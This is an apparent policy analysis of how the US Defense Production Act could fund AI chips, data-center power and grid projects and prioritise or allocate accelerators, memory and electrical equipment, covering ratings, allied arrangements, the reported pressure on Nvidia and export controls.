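In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to buy a 9.9 percent stake in Intel for $8.9 billion. It funded the purchase with $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that it had not yet paid and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program, under which Intel still had to deliver secure chips. The government also gave up its right to recover $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received, or to share in the profits from them. The deal gave taxpayers a share in Intel's gains but weakened their protection if the company failed to build the plants.

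The Commerce Department used the same approach in December 2025, when it signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million of CHIPS money in xLight, a startup developing lasers for chipmaking machines, in return for shares. The 15 percent ceiling in H.R. 7688 would not apply to either deal, because it covers only purchases under the Defense Production Act.

### Money for power lines

AI data centers also need a lot of electricity, and Title III has recently paid for more energy projects than chip projects. On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed five determinations that let the Department of Energy support grid infrastructure, large energy projects, petroleum, coal and natural gas. The law firm Pillsbury says this support could include grants, loans, purchase agreements and equity investments. All five used the same kind of waiver as Biden's chip determinations.

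The money comes from $1 billion that Congress appropriated for the Act in July 2025. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Department of Energy has announced:

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants;
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California;
- up to $50 million for an Appalachian Power transmission project in Virginia and West Virginia;
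- $42 million for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

These awards could use as much as $592 million. Yet in April 2026, the Department of War planned to spend the whole $1 billion on munitions and the chemicals used to make them. The law doesn't rank the two plans, though Roll Call reports that the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind. If the Department of Energy spends what it has announced, the Department of War cannot carry out its plan in full unless Congress provides more money.

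Appalachian Power expects to receive $40 million of the money to upgrade 14 miles of lines around Lynchburg, Virginia. The project should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity over two years. That is enough to power about two clusters of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, which need roughly 150 megawatts each.

Nothing in the published descriptions reserves that capacity for data centers. The passages Roll Call quotes from the grid determination mention transformers, transmission lines and conductors, but not data centers or AI, and Pillsbury's five categories don't include either. Most of Virginia's data centers are in the north of the state, outside Appalachian Power's territory. The project is a general grid upgrade rather than an AI program, though it may help new data centers connect to the grid.

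### The $30.4 billion request

Chips have been a small part of the Pentagon's recent Title III spending. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon put $20.7 million toward radiation-hardened chips and $256.5 million toward critical minerals, including a stake in a rare-earth mining business. Its fiscal 2026 plan contained no new money for microelectronics.

For fiscal 2027, the Department of War requested $30.4 billion for the Act, including $1.78 billion for microelectronics. The microelectronics money would go toward securing advanced packaging, high-power electronics and advanced chip manufacturing processes, among other things. It would be about seven times what the Pentagon has reported committing so far to radiation-hardened chips, circuit boards and packaging. The stated purpose is still to supply the military, but investment in packaging and advanced processes could also help companies that make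 AI chips.

All of the microelectronics money depends on Congress passing a funding law separate from annual appropriations. The Pentagon requested only $477 million for the Act through annual appropriations, none of it for chips. The other $29.95 billion would be mandatory funding, like the $1 billion Congress provided in July 2025. It is part of the $350 billion in mandatory funding that the Department of War (2026) requested.

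As of August 2026, Congress had not passed a defense appropriations act or annual defense policy act for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The stopgap spending law that expires on December 11 does not secure the $1.78 billion, since such laws generally continue existing programs at about their previous level. The money is still only a proposal, so chip companies cannot count on it.

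### Is the Act now a general subsidy program?

Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidize the industries they favor. The energy awards support his argument. Roll Call reported that officials announced several of them in October 2026 alongside Republican candidates in competitive races. The R Street Institute makes a similar free-market case in *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act*. It accepts that the law has uses in disasters but warns that the law can do more harm than good.

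Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, writes in *Rebooting Defense Production Act* that the Pentagon's offices for the Act are often understaffed and lack the expertise to evaluate many projects. A jump from a few hundred million dollars a year to $30 billion would make these problems much worse.

Supporters see a broader role for the law. Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, told a House subcommittee that the Act's purpose is to protect the health of both the military and civilian economies (*Testimony of Todd N. Tucker*, 2024). The Department of War argues more narrowly that American electronics suppliers are reluctant to take its small, unusual orders because the work would disrupt their commercial production. The military has to maintain weapons for decades, while commercial manufacturers change their products every year or so.

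The Pentagon's argument is convincing for radiation-hardened chips and small batches of specialized circuit boards, since private investors have little reason to pay for factories that serve one customer with small orders. It is much weaker for AI accelerators, which already attract enormous private investment. The problem there is that so much production is in Taiwan and South Korea, and moving it costs billions of dollars per plant. CHIPS grants and tax credits are large enough to influence whether companies move production, but the Title III awards made so far are too small.

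The argument also fits some energy projects better than others. New York officials have opposed the gas pipeline for years, and a subsidy does not remove their objections. Utilities can usually recover the cost of transmission lines from their customers, so Appalachian Power might have upgraded its lines without a subsidy. In that case, the federal money would mainly speed up the work or lower customers' bills.

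## Could the government direct AI chips and data-center equipment to chosen buyers?

A new chip plant takes years and billions of dollars to build. A priority rating works much faster and costs the government little beyond the price of the goods, because it only changes who gets them first. For AI hardware, its effect depends on how much of the work is done in the United States.

### A rated order for 10,000 accelerators

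Suppose the Pentagon orders 1,250 servers, containing 10,000 Nvidia accelerators in total, from a Texas manufacturer and needs them in six months. It would probably mark the order DO-A7, the code for military electronic and communications equipment.

The server maker must meet the date if it can, even if a commercial customer has to wait. Under the federal *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules (eCFR), it may have to divert goods that are ready to ship. If 300 finished servers containing 2,400 accelerators are waiting for a cloud company, and the maker has no other way to deliver to the Pentagon on time, it must send those servers to the Pentagon.

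For the other 7,600 accelerators, the server maker sends Nvidia an order with the same rating. Nvidia is an American company, so it must put this order ahead of its unrated ones. The rating has its greatest effect here, because Nvidia decides which customers get its finished accelerators. It sells millions a year, so 7,600 is well under 1 percent of its annual sales. It could probably fill the order by making a few large customers wait slightly longer.

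A much bigger order, or one for a new model not yet in stock, would depend on factories abroad. Nvidia would have to pass the rating on to its suppliers, but TSMC would have to honor it only in Arizona. Wafers made in Arizona have mostly gone to Taiwan for packaging, so the rating could speed up wafer production but have no force over packaging.

SK Hynix and Samsung could likewise treat a rated order for memory made in South Korea as an ordinary commercial request. Micron, the third large memory supplier, is American but makes most of its high-bandwidth memory in Asia. It is unclear whether a rated order sent to its headquarters in Idaho would require it to reschedule work at a plant in Taiwan or Japan.

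Nvidia has some influence over these factories as a customer. It books capacity at TSMC months ahead and could ask TSMC to use some of it for the Pentagon's accelerators instead of another Nvidia product. The rules require Nvidia to arrange its purchases in time to meet the delivery date, which arguably includes making such a request. TSMC would be acting on a customer's request rather than complying with American law. If the parts still came late, Nvidia would have to notify the server maker immediately, explain the delay and give a new delivery date.

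Giving one buyer priority delays another at every step. The cloud company that loses 300 servers gets them later, and the total supply of accelerators does not increase. Each rating also gives a buyer less advantage as the government rates more orders. If every order at a plant were DO-rated, the plant would simply fill them by due date.

### What allies can add

The Pentagon can request, but not require, priority for its orders in some foreign countries. The Department of War lists security-of-supply arrangements with 18 countries and a similar agreement with Canada. The 18 include South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan, which matters most for advanced chips.

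Some partner countries have voluntary codes of conduct in which companies agree to make every reasonable effort to give American defense orders priority. The department lists no code of conduct or participating companies for South Korea, so to get memory chips from SK Hynix, it would ask the South Korean defense ministry to ask the company for help.

This might well work for 10,000 accelerators in peacetime, since SK Hynix has good commercial reasons to keep Nvidia and the US government happy. It would be less reliable in a war that cut off Taiwan, when other governments would want the same chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) warns that a foreign company could benefit from priority access to American suppliers and later fail to reciprocate. The arrangements can also send scarce goods abroad, because they let partner governments request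 priority from American companies.

### Could a private data center qualify?

A private company can use a rating only for a program that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has found in writing to promote the national defense. The list of approved programs, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Schedule I to Part 700*, has no entry for AI or data centers, but it does include some broad categories, such as "private domestic production," "private domestic construction" and "designated programs."

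An AI company with a rated military contract would have the best case for buying equipment with a rating. The eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance* names computers as something a contractor can ask to buy this way if a shortage would delay its work. But the rating would cover only what the contract needs. If a tenth of a data center's servers did military work, the contract would not justify a rating for the rest.

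A data center that serves only commercial customers would have a harder time qualifying. Its owner could apply under the program for protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, which includes assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national or economic security. That might cover repairs to a cloud data center that banks and hospitals rely on, but the program is a poor fit for a new data center with accelerators for training AI models.

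The company would also have to show that it urgently needed the equipment and had made a reasonable effort to get it. Under the same rules, Commerce can refuse to help a company that is trying to "gain competitive advantage." AI companies compete for the same accelerators, so a rating for one would almost certainly give it an advantage over the others.

Recent White House policy doesn't help the applicant either. In August 2026, a revised national security technology strategy put less emphasis on data centers, according to TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage*. But the strategy doesn't decide who gets a rating, and an administration determined to help a particular data center could probably find a category for it. H.R. 7688 would make this harder by tying the priority power to a declared emergency or disaster.

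### Transformers and turbines

The government has clearer authority to direct electrical equipment, under the energy provision in Section 101(c). Under the Commerce regulations, the Department of Energy (a role that may pass to the Department of the Interior) first decides whether a project maximizes domestic energy supplies and whether the equipment is critical and essential to it. Commerce then decides whether the equipment is scarce and whether a rating is necessary. It can consider delivery times, factory utilization, imports and alternative suppliers.

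Buyers have waited years for large transformers and gas turbines, so scarcity would not be hard to show. It is harder to show that the project adds to energy supplies. A power plant does, but a data center only uses electricity. The case is less clear when a developer builds a gas plant beside its data center, because the plant produces energy but other customers may get none of it.

A priority rating would bind a turbine factory in South Carolina but not a transformer factory in South Korea. It could also divert a turbine from a utility that needs it just as much. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) describes grid funding, which avoids that problem because it pays for upgrades instead of moving one buyer ahead of another.

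### A proposal for the highest priority

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most direct proposal to use ratings for AI. In November 2024, it recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks). It wanted Congress to direct the defense secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating so that the program would have national priority. The commission saw AI as a race with China that the United States had to win.

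The proposal would let AI orders displace most other military work. The Pentagon reserves DX ratings for a short list of programs, such as nuclear missile submarines, because the ratings lose their value if too many orders have them. An "AI ecosystem" could include everything from accelerators to cooling pumps. A DX rating also has no more force in Taiwan than a DO rating.

Other proposals would leave the order of deliveries unchanged. Dodge's plan for a public cloud service relies on government purchases. OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 to extend the chip tax credit to AI servers, data centers and grid equipment. The largest AI companies have little reason to ask for priority ratings, since they are already among the suppliers' most important customers and a rating on another buyer's order could delay theirs.

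### Car chips in 2021 and memory in 2026

In 2021, carmakers idled factories because they could not get inexpensive chips. They had cut their orders early in the pandemic, and chip makers had sold the capacity to electronics companies. Some carmakers and politicians wanted the government to secure more chips for the auto industry. A coalition of chip makers and large technology companies urged the government to subsidize new factories instead of intervening in the shortage.

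The Biden administration used persuasion to seek chips for carmakers and did not rate their orders. In May 2021, Raimondo said she was pressing TSMC to give American carmakers priority. Ratings would have been a poor solution because ordinary passenger cars are hard to describe as a defense program, much of the missing capacity was in Asia, and diverting chips to carmakers would have taken them from other manufacturers.

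AI is the main cause of the 2026 memory shortage. Data centers need high-bandwidth memory, which competes for factory capacity with the ordinary memory in cars, phones and medical devices. In June, an industry coalition asked the Trump administration for urgent action (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). The shortage threatened to raise prices in the automotive, medical and telecommunications industries.

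A month later, the chip industry trade group SEMI warned the administration against "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions." Its members include Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung, which benefit from high memory prices. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* that SEMI favored tax breaks that would make consumer electronics cheaper and long-term contracts between memory makers and their customers. SEMI expected memory capacity to grow by 19 percent a year, still not enough to meet demand.

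It is unclear whether anyone formally asked the administration to use the Defense Production Act for memory chips. The coalition's call for urgent action and SEMI's warning could each support many policies, so neither is evidence of a specific plan for ratings or allocations.

The government could, in principle, use an allocation to limit how much memory data centers get. But the eCFR's *Allocation Actions* permits allocations only when priority ratings can't meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. High prices for phones and cars do not meet that test. An allocation must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers. It would not apply to the South Korean factories that make most of the memory.

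New factories would help more, but they could lead to overcapacity. Howell (2026) warns of this risk, as well as of shortages, in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Memory makers have often expanded during a boom and then lost money when prices collapsed. A priority rating doesn't address that risk, because it neither pays for a factory nor guarantees future sales.

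### Could the Act give the Pentagon leverage over Nvidia?

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president direct AI chips and data-center equipment to chosen buyers when this is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The government can require suppliers to fill certain orders ahead of others, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities. Section 101(b) limits its power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without significantly disrupting the material's normal civilian distribution and causing appreciable hardship.

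The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board to bring Huang back. According to Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, a Pentagon official said the discussions "never happened" and that none of the senior officials named had made such a proposal. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

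The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the Act does not let the president choose a company's chief executive. The reported threat was indirect. An unnamed administration official told the Post that the government could reduce Nvidia's profits by forcing it to move production to military projects.

The threat of placing priority-rated orders with Nvidia is weaker than it sounds. The Pentagon could use these ratings only to buy what an approved program needs, and Nvidia could charge its usual prices. A genuine order for 10,000 accelerators would barely affect its finances. A series of large orders could do more harm by delaying deliveries to its best customers, but officials would need a defense program that could use all those accelerators.

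A directive would be more dangerous for Nvidia because it can require a company to stop making a product or divert materials. It would still need a defense purpose, and reinstating an executive isn't one. If officials invented a defense purpose in order to punish the board, Nvidia could challenge the directive in court as pretextual.

But a threat can work even if the order behind it would fail in court. Nvidia's board would have had to consider months of uncertainty, unhappy customers and a dispute with a government that controls its export licenses. Companies answered Raimondo's questionnaire in 2021 after she threatened to use the Act to compel them. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to make the company remove safeguards from its AI models. These cases make the Post's account more plausible, though they do not confirm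 it.

### Ratings, export controls and the GAIN AI Act

A rating moves a product toward a particular buyer, while export controls stop a sale to certain foreign buyers and leave the seller free to choose among the rest. If the government blocks a shipment of accelerators to China, the Pentagon does not automatically get any of them. Nvidia can offer them to a cloud company in Texas or, where the rules allow, to one in France.

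Export controls reach further abroad than priority ratings, which TSMC can ignore at its Taiwanese plants. American export rules can cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology, even if the chips never enter the United States, so TSMC can't safely ignore those rules.

The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have required chip makers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. It would have helped any American buyer, whether or not the chips were for a defense program, but it would not have decided which American buyer came first. Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist, because the company did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones. The Senate included the proposal in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

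BIS adopted part of the idea a month later. In January 2026, it began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. Applicants had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American buyers. This requirement protected American customers without using the Defense Production Act, but it depended on whether BIS could check what the chip makers told it.

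In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in its export controls on AI chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Huang scandal.

### Could the minerals order be a model for chips?

The July 2026 action on critical minerals shows that the Act can also be used to keep goods in the country. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) makes the findings that Section 101(b) requires and tells the commerce secretary to take "all appropriate action," but it does not mention exports. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Delegates Defense Production Act Authority* (2026), says the purpose is to institute export restrictions. BIS's August order in effect restricted exports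 of tungsten scrap and black mass.

The same legal basis could cover chips, since they count as "materials" under the Act and nothing in Section 101 limits allocations to minerals. The president could find that AI accelerators are scarce and essential. The minerals determination, which gives no figures for supply, demand or military use, suggests that he would not need to publish much evidence.

The factual case would be harder to defend, though. Accelerators are scarce, but the military needs only a small share of them. The government would have to explain why it could not meet that need with ratings, which its own rules require it to consider first. If the Pentagon can get 10,000 accelerators by delaying a few commercial orders, it is hard to argue that Commerce must control the whole market. A large military computing program or the loss of Taiwan's factories would make the case for control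 much stronger.

The tungsten scrap and black mass that the order covers are already in the United States, but many accelerators go from Taiwan to server factories in Asia or Mexico and then to foreign customers without entering the country. The government could try to regulate Nvidia's sales from California, but Nvidia could argue that the Act does not cover goods that never enter American territory. Export controls avoid most of that dispute, so officials would gain little by using the Act just to block foreign sales of chips. An allocation would be more useful if they also wanted to decide which American buyers got the chips.
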